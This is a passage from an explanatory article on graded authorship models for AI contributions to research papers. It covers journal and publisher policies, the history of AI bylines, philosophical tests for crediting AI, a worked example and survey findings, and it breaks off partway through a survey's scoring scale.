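# Graded authorship models for generative AI contributions to research and writing

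## What authorship of a paper requires and what a graded model changes

A graded authorship model gives different contributions by generative AI different levels of recognition, instead of applying one rule to all AI use. Generative AI means systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, code or images on request. Researchers use them to polish prose, write code, analyse data and propose hypotheses. Journals don't accept the AI as an author, whatever it did, and they require the human authors to declare its use. A graded model would recognise a proposed hypothesis differently from a polished paragraph, and some versions would list the AI as an author for certain contributions.

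### What a byline is for

Hiring committees, funders and promotion panels use bylines to judge what a researcher has done, and readers use them to find out who answers for a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow well beyond medicine, begins *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* by stating that authorship confers credit, with academic, social and financial consequences, and implies accountability, the duty to answer for a work and to bear the consequences if it is wrong or dishonest. Careers also depend on databases that draw on bylines. MEDLINE, the main index of the medical literature, lists every name in the byline as an author.

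The ICMJE recommends that authors meet four criteria, and all four of them:

1. a substantial contribution to conceiving or designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version for publication;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part receive a proper investigation and an answer.

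The first two criteria concern contribution. A person meets the last two without adding any content, by approving the finished text and agreeing to answer for it afterwards, including the parts that somebody else wrote. The accountability criterion predates generative AI chatbots. The committee added it in 2013, after cases in which human authors could not or would not respond to enquiries about possible misconduct.

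The ICMJE says that a person who contributes enough to meet its first criterion for authorship should have the chance to review and approve the draft, and it warns research groups against withholding that chance to exclude a colleague. The authors decide who qualifies, and editors are not supposed to arbitrate. Anyone who does not meet all four criteria should be acknowledged instead. An AI that has run an analysis and written a draft has done the kind of work described in the first two criteria, but the ICMJE still excludes it from authorship because it cannot take responsibility for the result.

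### Contributor roles

A byline does not show who did what, so many journals also print a statement of contributions. These statements usually draw on the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of 14 roles. The roles are conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation (doing the experiments or collecting the data), methodology, project administration, resources (supplying materials or equipment), software, supervision, validation (checking that results hold up), visualization, writing (original draft), and writing (review and editing). For example, Daniel Routledge signed the editorial *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) on behalf of the journal's staff editors, and the journal lists conceptualization and both writing roles under Routledge's name.

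A list of contributor roles records what people did but does not set how much they must do to qualify as authors, so it cannot serve as a test of authorship. Funding acquisition, supervision and project administration are all CRediT roles, yet the ICMJE says that raising money, general supervision and administrative support do not by themselves make anyone an author. The committee also says that contribution statements remove much of the ambiguity about who did what, but leave open the quantity and quality of contribution that authorship requires. That question would remain open if journals accepted the proposals to include AI systems in the CRediT list.

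### AI systems on the byline, 2019 to 2023

Software was listed as an author before journals had a rule against it. In 2019 Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, published a book-length summary of recent research on lithium-ion batteries and listed "Beta Writer" as the author. Beta Writer was an algorithm that researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt had developed for the purpose. The publisher presented the book as an experiment, and it caused little trouble.

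OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks AI authorship went from a curiosity to a policy question. That December, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) that tested the chatbot on the US medical licensing examination listed it among its twelve authors. An article on the drug rapamycin in the journal *Oncoscience* also listed it as an author that month, and in January 2023 an editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice* listed one human and ChatGPT as its authors. The nursing journal later corrected the byline, and the examination study listed only its eleven human authors when it came out in *PLOS Digital Health* in February 2023.

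*Nature* responded on 24 January 2023 by ruling that it would accept no large language model (the type of system behind ChatGPT) as an author and that researchers who used one should document this in the paper. *Science* went further and barred AI-generated text, figures and images. In *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (2023), Kaebnick, Magnus and other editors of bioethics and humanities journals thought *Science*’s ban too broad and perhaps impossible to enforce. *Science* dropped the ban in November 2023 and began to allow AI-written content that authors declared, as Times Higher Education reported in *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023).

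Publishers hardly disputed that an AI should not be listed as an author. They argued that an author must be accountable and that an AI cannot be. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, issued its position on 13 February 2023, and the ICMJE followed in May. By October, Kaebnick and colleagues had described the exclusion of AI authors as an apparent industry consensus.

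### The rules in force in late 2026

COPE still holds the position it published in February 2023, that AI tools "cannot meet the requirements for authorship as they cannot take responsibility" for a submission (COPE, 2023). COPE adds that a tool without legal standing cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The human authors are fully responsible for their manuscript, including anything an AI produced, and must state which tool they used and how.

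In January, the ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its guidance. The ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* states that authors "should not list or cite AI" as an author. They must disclose their use of AI when they submit, in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection, analysis or figures belongs in the methods section. The ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failure to disclose may require correction and can in some circumstances amount to misconduct.

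A note about AI in the acknowledgements is a disclosure that the authors used it and for what. The note does not by itself mean that the ICMJE is giving the AI credit for contributing something of value. A human helper is acknowledged for specified work, and editors should ask for that person's written permission because readers may take the mention as an endorsement of the findings.

Among the large publishers, Springer Nature has made the most elaborate distinctions. Its earlier policy page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conceded a little to the future: large language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria". The word "currently" is gone from the answer on authorship in the present *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, which classes AI as a tool that nobody can hold accountable. According to the press release *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies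 and guidance* (2026), of 10 September, the publisher now looks at how a researcher used AI, and at what risk, rather than at whether they used it. The guidance sorts uses into three colours:

- Green covers help with expression or organisation that introduces no new intellectual content, such as polishing the language.
- Amber covers uses that may influence interpretation, such as suggesting a statistical test or finding patterns in exploratory data. Authors must verify and disclose them.
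- Red covers what the publisher forbids, including fabricated data, AI-generated hypotheses that authors present as human work, and the assignment of authorship to an AI.

Springer Nature now also wants authors to declare AI copy editing, which its earlier policy exempted. Zhang (2026) writes in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that Elsevier requires no declaration for basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation, but does require one for substantive changes to sentence structure, organisation or content. Elsevier, too, holds the human authors accountable for the whole work.

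None of these bodies has relaxed the rule on authorship as the systems have become more capable. The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (fourth edition, October 2026) say that AI could become "a fundamental partner or tool" in research and cite recent mathematical problems that AI solved or helped to solve, but they still hold researchers and their institutions accountable. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, takes the same position on systems that can do research independently, and would not call them scientists either.

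Disclosure now has to do more than it used to, and so far it works badly. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, in which 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose. Only 36% kept a record of their AI use during research, and 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work. One respondent admitted to making their AI use undetectable because they didn't know what to declare. A graded model would require more from these researchers than a declaration does, because to grade the AI's contribution, they would need a record of it.

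### An invented example

The following invented case will help compare the models. Ana poses a question about a tutoring programme and collects data on 400 pupils. An AI proposes one of the three hypotheses, chooses and runs the regression, and writes a 6,000-word draft, of which 3,600 words remain in the final paper. Ben reruns the code and corrects one error. Ana and Ben both approve the paper.

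A regression is a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with others, here perhaps how a test score varies with factors such as hours of tutoring. Choosing a regression involves judgement about which variables to include, so the AI does more than arithmetic in the analysis.

Ana clearly meets the first ICMJE criterion. Ben's claim is weaker because he reran code and corrected one error, and the authors have to judge whether that is enough to count as a "substantial" contribution to the analysis. Both have approved the paper, but to be listed as authors they must also have drafted or critically reviewed the text and agree to be accountable for all of it, including the regression that neither of them chose. The AI has a stronger claim than Ben on the first two criteria but none on the last two, approval and accountability.

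The paper would therefore list two authors, Ana and Ben. They would describe the AI's writing in the acknowledgements and its regression in the methods section. It is less clear where they would report its hypothesis, because the ICMJE gives examples for AI help with writing, data, analysis and figures but none for ideas. At a Springer Nature journal, passing the hypothesis off as Ana's would be a red use. The draft might also be a problem, because the publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* also tells authors not to have AI write entire manuscripts.

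Suppose that the paper gets through. Its byline is the same as it would have been if the AI had only corrected the punctuation.

### Three choices that define a graded model

The designer of a graded model has to decide what to grade. The model can grade the kind of contribution, so that a hypothesis might rank above a regression and a regression above prose. It can also grade the amount. In the example, the AI supplied one hypothesis in three, and Ana and Ben kept 60% of the words it drafted. The AI's share of the final paper can't be worked out from that 60%, because the paper's length isn't given in the example. A third option is to grade autonomy, or how much of a task the AI did without human direction. On that scale, it matters a good deal that the AI chose the regression rather than running one Ana had specified. The same paper can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

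A grade can earn, from lowest to highest, disclosure alone, acknowledgement, contributor status or authorship. A contributor is anyone or anything whose part in a work is recorded, on the byline or off it. Springer Nature's colours are not a graded model in this sense, because they sort AI uses by risk and grant permission, not recognition. The AI receives no recognition for either a green use or a properly declared amber use.

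The last choice is the authorship threshold, the point on a graded scale at which a contribution earns a place on the byline. Where the threshold is set can alone decide who qualifies. The AI in the example would very likely qualify if authorship required writing at least half of the surviving draft, but would not if it required contributing at least half of the hypotheses. A designer may also set no threshold.

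A model that allows an AI on the byline has to address the third and fourth ICMJE criteria, because under the present rules no amount of contribution makes up for failing to meet them. Its designers can drop the two criteria for AI systems, let a human meet them on the AI's behalf, or argue that an AI can meet them. The tutoring paper might then list three authors, with Ana and Ben answering for the AI's work. Any such model conflicts with the current policies of COPE, the ICMJE and Springer Nature.

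Other models keep the AI out of the byline and grade its contributions in a separate statement. Ana and Ben would remain the sole authors, and the statement would credit the AI as a contributor to the hypotheses, the analysis and the draft, with a grade for each. A journal could adopt such a model without changing its authorship rule, but it would have to accept that an AI can receive credit, which merely disclosing AI use does not give.

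## Philosophical tests for when an AI contribution deserves credit

A journal that wanted to credit the AI for its part in the tutoring paper would first have to decide which contributions deserve credit. Two groups of philosophers have proposed ways to decide. In January 2023, one group proposed asking two questions about a finished text. In 2024, the other listed features for comparing everyone and everything that helped make a work, including the AI. The proposals often agree, but they differ on contributions that somebody else could easily have made and on those that leave little trace in the final wording.

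### Continuity and creditworthiness

Six days after *Nature* ruled out language models as authors, philosophers at California Polytechnic State University published a reply. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *AI-Assisted Authorship* (2023) questions how *Nature* justified its rule and proposes two considerations for deciding when scholars are required to credit an AI writer:

- Continuity is how substantially the AI's contributions carry through to the final product.
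- Creditworthiness is whether a product of this kind would typically earn a human author academic or professional credit.

Continuity is a matter of degree, ranging from none when the author deletes an AI's draft to complete when the author uses it unchanged. Creditworthiness depends on the kind of document. A journal article normally earns its writer credit, but a routine email to a colleague does not, so an AI that wrote the whole email would not need to be mentioned. Neither depends on what the AI is like inside or whether it could enjoy the credit.

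Creditworthiness takes its standard from existing practice, so it is easy to apply wherever that practice is settled. But it applies to the product as a whole. The tutoring paper is a journal article, so it passes, and the result is the same for the AI's draft, its regression and its hypothesis. To distinguish these contributions, a journal would have to consider each one separately and ask, for example, whether a person who had supplied only the regression would normally get credit for it. That extension is reasonable, but it introduces a good deal of disagreement, because research fields differ in how they treat statisticians, research assistants and colleagues with good ideas.

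Continuity needs a unit of measurement. Measured in words, 60% of the AI's draft carried through. But a word count misses an argument that survives in new sentences, and it counts in full a stock phrase that anybody would have written.

HKU Law (2026) describes a way to measure the human's share of a text by information instead of words. The information in a text is roughly how hard the text is to predict, and the human's share is the percentage by which this falls for someone who knows what the human put in. Suppose the tutoring draft contains 50,000 bits, and knowing Ana's instructions to the AI reduces this to 35,000. Her instructions then account for 15,000 bits, or 30% of the draft. In the researchers' experiments, the measure distinguished well between different degrees of human contribution across several creative domains. But it doesn't measure how much a contribution matters. Inserting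 "not" into the main conclusion would reverse its meaning but might add only a few bits.

Ideas are harder to follow through drafts than words are, even with good records. A workshop that Northeastern University describes includes a "Documentation Trap Activity", in which participants receive a finished report, its earlier drafts and a complete log of the team's exchanges with an AI. They then have to reconstruct who came up with what and whose ideas survived. The organisers assume that documenting AI use is not enough to settle those questions.

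### Credit shared across a collective

Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, argue that it is misleading to ask who the creator of an AI-assisted work is, because most such works have no single creator. On their view, which they call collective-centred creation, a collective makes the work, and each member deserves credit according to the nature and significance of its contribution. The collective may include the user, the AI system, its developers and the people whose writing or pictures went into its training data. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark use "creator" for any person or thing that contributes significantly to an output, so in their sense an AI can be a creator without being an artist or an author.

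The account doesn't exclude anything in advance. Pencils and hard drives fail to qualify only because they score poorly on the relevant features. Khosrowi and colleagues develop these features mainly by discussing image generators, then extend them to text and code.

**Relevance and non-redundancy** come from a counterfactual test, which compares the actual output with the one that would have existed without the contribution. If a friend only hands a painter her brushes, the painting would have been the same without him, because she or somebody else could have fetched them. A friend who suggests the composition and argues over the texture makes a difference to the painting, and the painter might struggle to replace him. His contribution can pass the test even if she would have painted something without him.

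**Control.** A contributor has control to the extent that it can steer an output precisely or hold it steady. This requires only causal power over how the output turns out, not intention. A contributor can also have control without exercising it. For example, an artist who gets the image she wants at the first attempt still has control if she would have successfully corrected a bad one.

The **originality** test applies to the contribution, not the output. A user who asks for an image of a wheel of cheese shaped like Donald Trump rolling down a hill has contributed an original idea if nobody has had it before. The system may also contribute something original by working out how the scene would look. Khosrowi and colleagues find this most plausible when users can't picture the result, such as when they ask for an image of the feeling of not having told their parents "I love you" often enough.

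**Time and effort.** The friend who hands over brushes might earn some claim after all by doing it for hundreds of hours. For an AI, the authors count the computation used to produce the output. They concede that this is a crude measure and that effort spent inefficiently should not count for much. They include time and effort because some contributors make sacrifices that the other features would not capture. That reason fits people better than machines. Somebody pays for the computing and electricity behind a draft, but it's hard to see what the AI has given up.

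**Leadership and independence.** Leadership means steering the work with a specific intention. Khosrowi and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot lead because they lack intentions. Independence means contributing without detailed guidance. Khosrowi and colleagues allow AI systems a thin form of independence, since the people who build a system don't fully determine what it learns.

Both judgements date from a time when AI systems mostly answered one prompt at a time. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) considers recent efforts to use machine learning to set the research agenda, not just carry out research tasks. The case for independence is much stronger if a system chooses the question and works on it for days. Leadership would still depend on whether the system has intentions, a disputed question in the philosophy of mind that a journal could not settle.

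**Directness** adjusts the weight of all the other features. A patron who lends a painter a studio may be indispensable, but has a weaker claim to credit because the loan does not shape any particular painting. Developers' claims are weaker for the same reason, since they build a system that can make images but don't normally make any specific one. An AI system scores high on directness because its computations produce the output.

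People whose work is in the training data also have a weaker claim to credit because their contribution is less direct, but they can still have one. Khosrowi and colleagues imagine a digital artist whose distinctive style an image generator can now imitate. If the developers retrained the generator without his pictures, it could no longer do this, and if his palette had been warmer, the imitations would be warmer too. Khosrowi and colleagues therefore consider him a distant co-creator of the imitations. A man who has posted 27 ordinary photographs of his cat has no such claim, because the generator's cat pictures would not look recognisably different without them.

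No single feature is necessary or sufficient for a claim to credit. Two of the paper's cases show how the features combine. In one, a man types "cat on a mat" into the image generator Stable Diffusion and picks the first of four results. He has no ideas about composition or style and couldn't have made the picture without the software, so Stable Diffusion has the stronger claim. In the other, an experienced artist wants a picture of a polluted ocean in the palm of a hand for an environmental campaign. She starts from her own sketch, works through a long series of images, fixes the pose of the hand, and could have made something similar in Photoshop, so Stable Diffusion is closer to a tool.

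Some readers will object that a machine isn't the kind of thing that can deserve credit. Khosrowi and colleagues reply with a variation on the cat example. Suppose the man had instead asked an artistic friend, who looked at some cat pictures and casually sketched a few versions. She would get credit. Her contribution is similar in form to the software's, so crediting her but not the software begs the question. They add that credit for the picture, however little, has to go somewhere, and it can't all go to the man.

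The comparison with the friend means that anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently has to justify the difference. The claim that someone or something must deserve the credit is weaker. Nobody deserves credit for a handsome pebble, and a machine-made picture might be partly like that. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), an overview of the field, reports that some philosophers take roughly this view of AI outputs and call them authorless works. On that view, the man can lose credit for the cat without the software gaining any.

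### Why control is zero-sum

Khosrowi and colleagues hold that the less control a user exercises over an output, the more the system has. This follows from their definition of control, which depends on how firmly the output's features would have stayed the same under different circumstances and on who is responsible for that firmness. A user who types "cat on a mat" does not determine the colours, the pose or the style. The picture still has all three, so on their account the system determines whatever the user leaves open.

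Control is especially useful for telling a creator from a tool. In their comparison, the campaign artist and the software both score high on relevance, effort and originality, but only the artist can score high on control.

Control can also vary between aspects of a work. In the paper's example, a novelist who is stuck for an idea asks ChatGPT for an original plan and follows it exactly. ChatGPT has a great deal of control over the general course of the story but almost none over the wording of each page. The user and the system can therefore each have more control over a different aspect of the same work, although control remains zero-sum within each aspect.

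Two qualifications weaken the claim. First, the authors acknowledge that other parties can also have control, such as developers who train a system to refuse certain requests, so control that the user loses does not necessarily pass to the system. Second, an image generator starts from random noise, and the authors stress that the same prompt can give dramatically different pictures depending on the starting point. If a different random number would have produced a different cat, it is not obvious that the software kept the picture the same any more than the man did, and some of the control may belong to nobody.

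A rival view gives more weight to selection. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) locates human authorship in control of the "evaluative framework", which means deciding what counts as a good work, which outputs to keep and how to combine them. Khosrowi and colleagues compare a user who would have been happy with many different results to someone browsing a gallery, which they call "a fine role to play" but different from being a creator. The two views can lead to the same conclusion about a casual user, who has no standard to apply, but they differ more over Ana and Ben, who cut 2,400 words from the AI's draft. If they chose what to cut and keep by a clear standard of what the paper should say, the surviving text is easier to attribute to them under *What Makes Creation Human?*. On the collective-centred account, the AI would still have a claim to the sentences it composed.

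### Why there is no formula

Khosrowi and colleagues do not weight their features, combine them into a total score or set a threshold for counting as a creator. They say that people reasonably disagree about who created what, and they want criteria that help show where the disagreement lies. They also doubt that concepts disputed for centuries, such as causation, agency and originality, will yield a short list of clearly separate features. Control and leadership overlap, for example, so adding them might count the same thing twice.

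The tests are also hard to apply in practice. The counterfactual test requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on how precisely one describes the output. Without Stable Diffusion, the man could not have made that exact image, but he might have made another picture of a cat on a mat. There is no common unit for comparing a person's hours with a machine's computations. The paper invites computer scientists to work on measuring control, originality and the difference a contribution makes.

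Computer scientists have produced formulas for narrower problems. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026) examines a formal version of the counterfactual test that Livni, Moran, Nissim and Pabbaraju proposed in 2024. The test requires an algorithm to return, along with its output, a list of credited inputs that includes every input on which the output significantly depends. It doesn't measure how much credit each input deserves.

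*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) divides credit among creators whose work is in an AI's context when it writes an answer. It treats them as players in a coalitional game, in which groups generate value by working together. A division of that value is in the "core", a standard idea from game theory, if no group of players receives less than it could have generated by itself.

The method needs a quantity to divide, such as revenue or user engagement, and an estimate of what each group of creators would have produced without the others. Nobody has a comparable figure for the scholarly value of the tutoring paper, or for the value it would have had with Ana's data and Ben's check but without the AI's hypothesis. Both formal approaches also assign credit to the sources that an AI draws on, not to the AI. They could help identify a researcher whose published idea the AI had reused,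 but not decide whether the AI deserves credit alongside Ana and Ben.

### The tutoring paper under both proposals

Strictly, the collective-centred account covers only an AI system's direct output. Khosrowi and colleagues set aside output that users have reworked, though they invite readers to try applying the account to it too. The AI's original 6,000 words fall within the account's scope, but applying it to the paper that Ana and Ben finished is an extension. If we extend it this way, the features might apply to the AI's three contributions as follows.

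| Feature | Draft | Regression | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | High for the wording, low for the findings | High | High for one of three questions |
| Non-redundancy | Fairly low, if Ana could have written it up herself | Depends on how standard the choice was | Depends on whether Ana would have thought of it |
| Control | Shared, after heavy editing | Mostly the AI's | High over what the paper tests, none over the answer |
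| Originality | Probably low | Low for a standard model | Possibly high |
| Time and effort | Modest | Small | Very small |
| Leadership | None | None | None |
| Independence | Some | Considerable | Considerable |
| Directness | High | High | Fairly high |

The draft does better under continuity and creditworthiness, because most of it survived and a person who wrote the first draft of a journal article would normally get some credit. The collective-centred account is less favourable. Without the AI, Ana would presumably have written up the same data and reached the same findings in different sentences. She and Ben also cut or replaced 40% of the words, and they have some control over the rest if they read it closely enough to correct any mistakes. The AI still deserves credit for the prose, although that isn't what makes the paper worth reading.

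Both proposals favour crediting the regression, for different reasons. The analysis went into the paper with one correction, so continuity is nearly complete. Fields differ on whether such an analysis is creditworthy on its own, but a statistician who chose the method and ran it would have a good case for some recognition. On the collective-centred account, choosing the method matters more than running it. If the AI decided which variables to include, it controlled part of what the paper found. Ben's check takes back some of that control, but perhaps not much, because rerunning code only shows whether it does what it is supposed to do. He shares control over the choice of model only if he knew enough to reject a bad one and would have done so.

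The tests differ most on the hypothesis. It may be the AI's smallest contribution by word count, at a sentence or two, but the idea carried through entirely. Creditworthiness doesn't help much, because people who suggest a hypothesis get anything from a place on the byline to no mention at all, depending on the field and how well they know the authors. The collective-centred account comes closer to an answer. The hypothesis resembles the plan that ChatGPT supplied to the novelist. Khosrowi and colleagues judge that ChatGPT had a claim to be a co-creator of that novel, even though the novelist wrote all of it, because the plan was original, she would not have thought of it, and it shaped the whole book. The hypothesis shaped only a third of the questions in the tutoring paper, so the AI's claim is smaller but of the same kind.

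It would fail if the idea were not new. Khosrowi and colleagues say that if ChatGPT's plan turned out to closely resemble existing novels, those novelists should share the credit. An AI trained on much of the extensive research on tutoring may well propose something that a researcher has already proposed. Ana would then owe that researcher a citation, regardless of what she owed the AI.

Hypotheses are also becoming easier to come up with. Velikov and fellow researchers used AI to produce nearly 400 complete finance papers, including the hypotheses, in roughly 12 hours, Penn State reports. A hypothesis that is one of hundreds generated this way is easier to replace than one that took a colleague years of experience with schools. Recognising which of the hundreds was worth testing might still deserve credit, but in the tutoring example it isn't clear who did that.

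The AI may deserve credit for the hypothesis even if it doesn't understand what it proposed. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue against requiring a discoverer to have capacities such as awareness of its own thinking or a broad understanding of the subject. They warn that under such a requirement, AI-driven science would be "a markedly impoverished enterprise". If they are right about discoveries, it would be odd to set a higher bar for a suggestion that Ana then had to test.

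### Hard cases

**A short contribution that decides the result.** Suppose the AI had only pointed out that the pupils who received the most tutoring had started furthest behind, so the regression should include pupils' earlier test scores. Ana adds the scores, and the tutoring programme, which had looked useless, turns out to help.

When an AI's brief remark reverses a paper's conclusion, a word count gives the AI no credit, and the information measure would give it very little. Continuity does better if it tracks the idea, which the authors adopted whole. But continuity measures only how much of a contribution survives, and a comma can survive as completely as an insight. It must be combined with some measure of importance, and creditworthiness provides one only if the field customarily credits decisive remarks. The counterfactual test handles the case easily, because without the remark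 the paper would reach the opposite conclusion. The remark took no time, but the collective-centred account doesn't require effort for a claim to credit.

Suppose an AI writes a 6,000-word draft and Ana rewrites every sentence. If she keeps the order of the argument, the choice of comparisons and the explanation of the third result, the AI has still contributed to the final version. Judging credit by word count would overlook these contributions, because none of the AI's words remain.

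It is harder to say what credit the AI deserves if Ana disliked everything about the draft and wrote something quite different because reading it had shown her what to avoid. Under the continuity test, the AI gets no credit because nothing from the draft carried through to her paper. Under the counterfactual test alone, the AI would get credit because Ana would have written a different paper without the bad draft, but so would every provocation, wrong turn and irritating conversation that influenced a work. Requiring directness limits this, since the draft affected the paper only through Ana's reaction to it. Here continuity gives the more sensible result with fewer conditions.

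Suppose an AI runs an analysis that any statistician would have run the same way. Continuity is complete, and people get credit for routine analysis, so the first proposal favours crediting the AI. The collective-centred account favours treating it as something close to a tool, because the analysis was relevant but redundant and unoriginal. Khosrowi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a freelance copywriter has ChatGPT write the text for a Mexican restaurant's website. The result resembles the text of many other restaurants' websites, so nobody scores highly, and they conclude there is little credit to share out.

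This case exposes a weakness in the counterfactual test. If any statistician would have run the same regression, then the human statistician who ran it was redundant too, yet most people would still give that person some credit. The same goes for Ben, if any careful reader of the code would have caught the error. Philosophers who study causation call this problem preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced, so removing the first changes nothing. The effort feature supports crediting the human statistician, who spent an afternoon on the work, but it supports less credit for an AI that finished in seconds.

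The test's result also depends on what is assumed to replace the AI. When Khosrowi and colleagues consider the friend with the brushes, they allow that somebody else might have filled in for him. But when they rate Stable Diffusion as hard to replace, they compare it with the man working without any image generator. If they had allowed him a rival generator, Stable Diffusion would have looked much easier to replace. A journal that adopted the test would have to specify which comparison to use. Ana's AI was redundant if she could have got the same regression from another company's model, but close to indispensable if her alternative was to work with no statistical help.

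Neither proposal works best in all these cases. Continuity is better at excluding contributions that did not survive into the final work, and the counterfactual test is better at finding small ones that mattered. Assessors using a graded model could first check whether any of the AI's words or ideas survive, and then judge what difference they made.

### Deserving credit and being an author

An AI could pass every one of these tests and still not be an author. Khosrowi and colleagues distinguish creators from authors with the case of a student who has ChatGPT write an essay on climate change and justice between generations, prompting it for one passage at a time and combining the results. He may have prompted with some ingenuity and made independent choices about which system to use and how to arrange the passages, so he has a claim to be one of the essay's creators. But he isn't its author,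 because he controls its form and not its content. An essay is supposed to contain the writer's own argument, and he may not notice if the one he hands in commits him to an absurd conclusion.

By the same distinction, if Ana and Ben don't understand the regression, they could have good claims as creators of the paper but weaker ones as its authors, at least for that part. This doesn't make the AI an author. The account covers who made something and explicitly leaves aside the further requirements of authorship.

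Continuity and creditworthiness also leave a gap between credit and authorship, though it is easier to overlook because the California group developed the two considerations in reply to a rule about authorship. They determine when an AI writer must receive credit, and "academic or professional credit" covers more than a byline. Getting from credit to authorship requires another premise, such as that an AI should receive whatever a human would have received for the same work. Even then, the ICMJE's requirements of approval and accountability would keep the AI off the byline.

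The editor of the philosophy journal *Ethics* has floated guidelines that would give an AI credit but not authorship. According to Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, a philosopher who used an AI to generate objections, or replies to them, would have to cite it, because authors should not take credit for work that isn't theirs. By that reasoning, Ana should cite the AI for the hypothesis even if the AI could never benefit from the citation.

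People can also be authors of text that they didn't write. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare a researcher who has an AI produce the whole draft to a senior author, the head of a laboratory who may direct a study but write little of the paper. If the comparison holds, Ana's authorship does not depend on how many of the 3,600 surviving words are hers.

In 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Anthropic's Claude. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares the arrangement to a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student.

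 A PhD student who did what Claude did would ordinarily expect to be named as an author.

The case reverses the one about the novelist. Khosrowi and colleagues suggest that if she had written the plan and ChatGPT the novel, ChatGPT might seem a mere tool for realising her vision. That only partly fits Goldstein's article, because Claude also developed some of the argument, which is most of what readers value in philosophy. Continuity and the counterfactual test would both give Claude a large share of the credit. Within the month, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content rather than work out a share, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

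Whether an AI's contribution can make it an author depends on what else authorship requires. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that an AI cannot answer for a paper by explaining and defending it when challenged, but denies that authorship in the sciences requires this. He sets out three options for journals. They could drop responsibility as a criterion. They could keep it and exclude AI systems, but would then have to substantially revise how they treat human authors. Or they could ask each author to take responsibility only for a particular intellectual contribution.

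If journals dropped the criterion, the AI's regression and hypothesis might be enough to put it on the byline of the tutoring paper. If they kept it in full, they could credit the AI only outside the byline. Under local responsibility, Ben could answer for his check of the code and Ana for her question and data, but somebody would still have to answer for the choice of regression.

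## What surveys show about credit for different kinds of AI help

Researchers have surveyed the public, office workers and journal editors in several studies about how much credit an AI deserves for its part in a text. The most useful studies describe a text written with help and vary the help from one participant to the next. Participants generally give more credit for some contributions than for others, as a graded model would. They also tend to give an AI less credit than a person for the same work, and it isn't obvious whether that is prejudice or good judgement.

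### A short novel written with help

In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) asked 602 people to consider a writer who had a high, medium or low level of help with a short novel from either a person or an AI. Participants judged the writer and the assistant on authorship, creatorship (roughly, having made the work) and responsibility, and judged how important it was to disclose the help.

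Participants gave the writer less authorship, creatorship and responsibility the more help she had, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI had helped her. But they gave a human assistant more of all three than an AI that provided the same level of help.

In these results, the writer loses the same amount of credit whether a person or an AI helps her, but an AI gains less than a person would. If credit is a fixed quantity, some of it therefore goes to nobody. Khosrowi and colleagues would object, since they hold that credit for a picture has to go somewhere. The participants' judgements fit better with the view that what an AI adds is partly authorless.

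Participants also thought it more important to disclose a person's help than an AI's. They may have seen disclosure mainly as something the writer owes the helper. Unlike an AI, a ghostwriter loses out by going unmentioned. Journals have a further reason to want AI use declared, because readers and reviewers may need to know what to check.

Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, cite this experiment in favour of graded authorship, writing that Formosa and colleagues argue for an approach in which some types of AI contribution may qualify for authorship. That goes further than the experiment's abstract, where Formosa and colleagues say only that the results help us understand emerging norms. Formosa and Bankins returned to the experiment in a later paper, *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026), where they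 summarise it as showing that more help lowers the writer's standing, whether the help comes from an AI or a person.

The results support only part of what Lepori and colleagues conclude. Judgements did vary with the degree of help, so a rule that treats all help alike doesn't fit those judgements. But the experiment compared degrees of help rather than types, and an AI that scores below a human assistant could still be above or below the threshold for authorship.

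### Seventeen contributions on one scale

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of IBM, where all three researchers work, directly about authorship levels. Their questions covered the kind of contribution, its amount and the partner's initiative, which is close to what a graded model would call autonomy. Each participant imagined writing a research paper, a health advice article or technical documentation with a partner. The partner was an AI system for 77 participants and a colleague for the other 78. Each participant rated only one kind of partner, so they could not adjust their answers about one to match their answers about the other.

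Participants chose among seven ways to divide the authorship, and the researchers converted the answers into scores:

- -3: you are the sole author, and your partner gets no credit
- -2: you are the primary author, and your partner gets an acknowledgement
- -1: you are the primary author, and your partner is the secondary author
- 0: you are equal authors
- +1: your partner is the primary author, and you are the secondary author
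- +2: your partner is the primary author, and you get an acknowledgement
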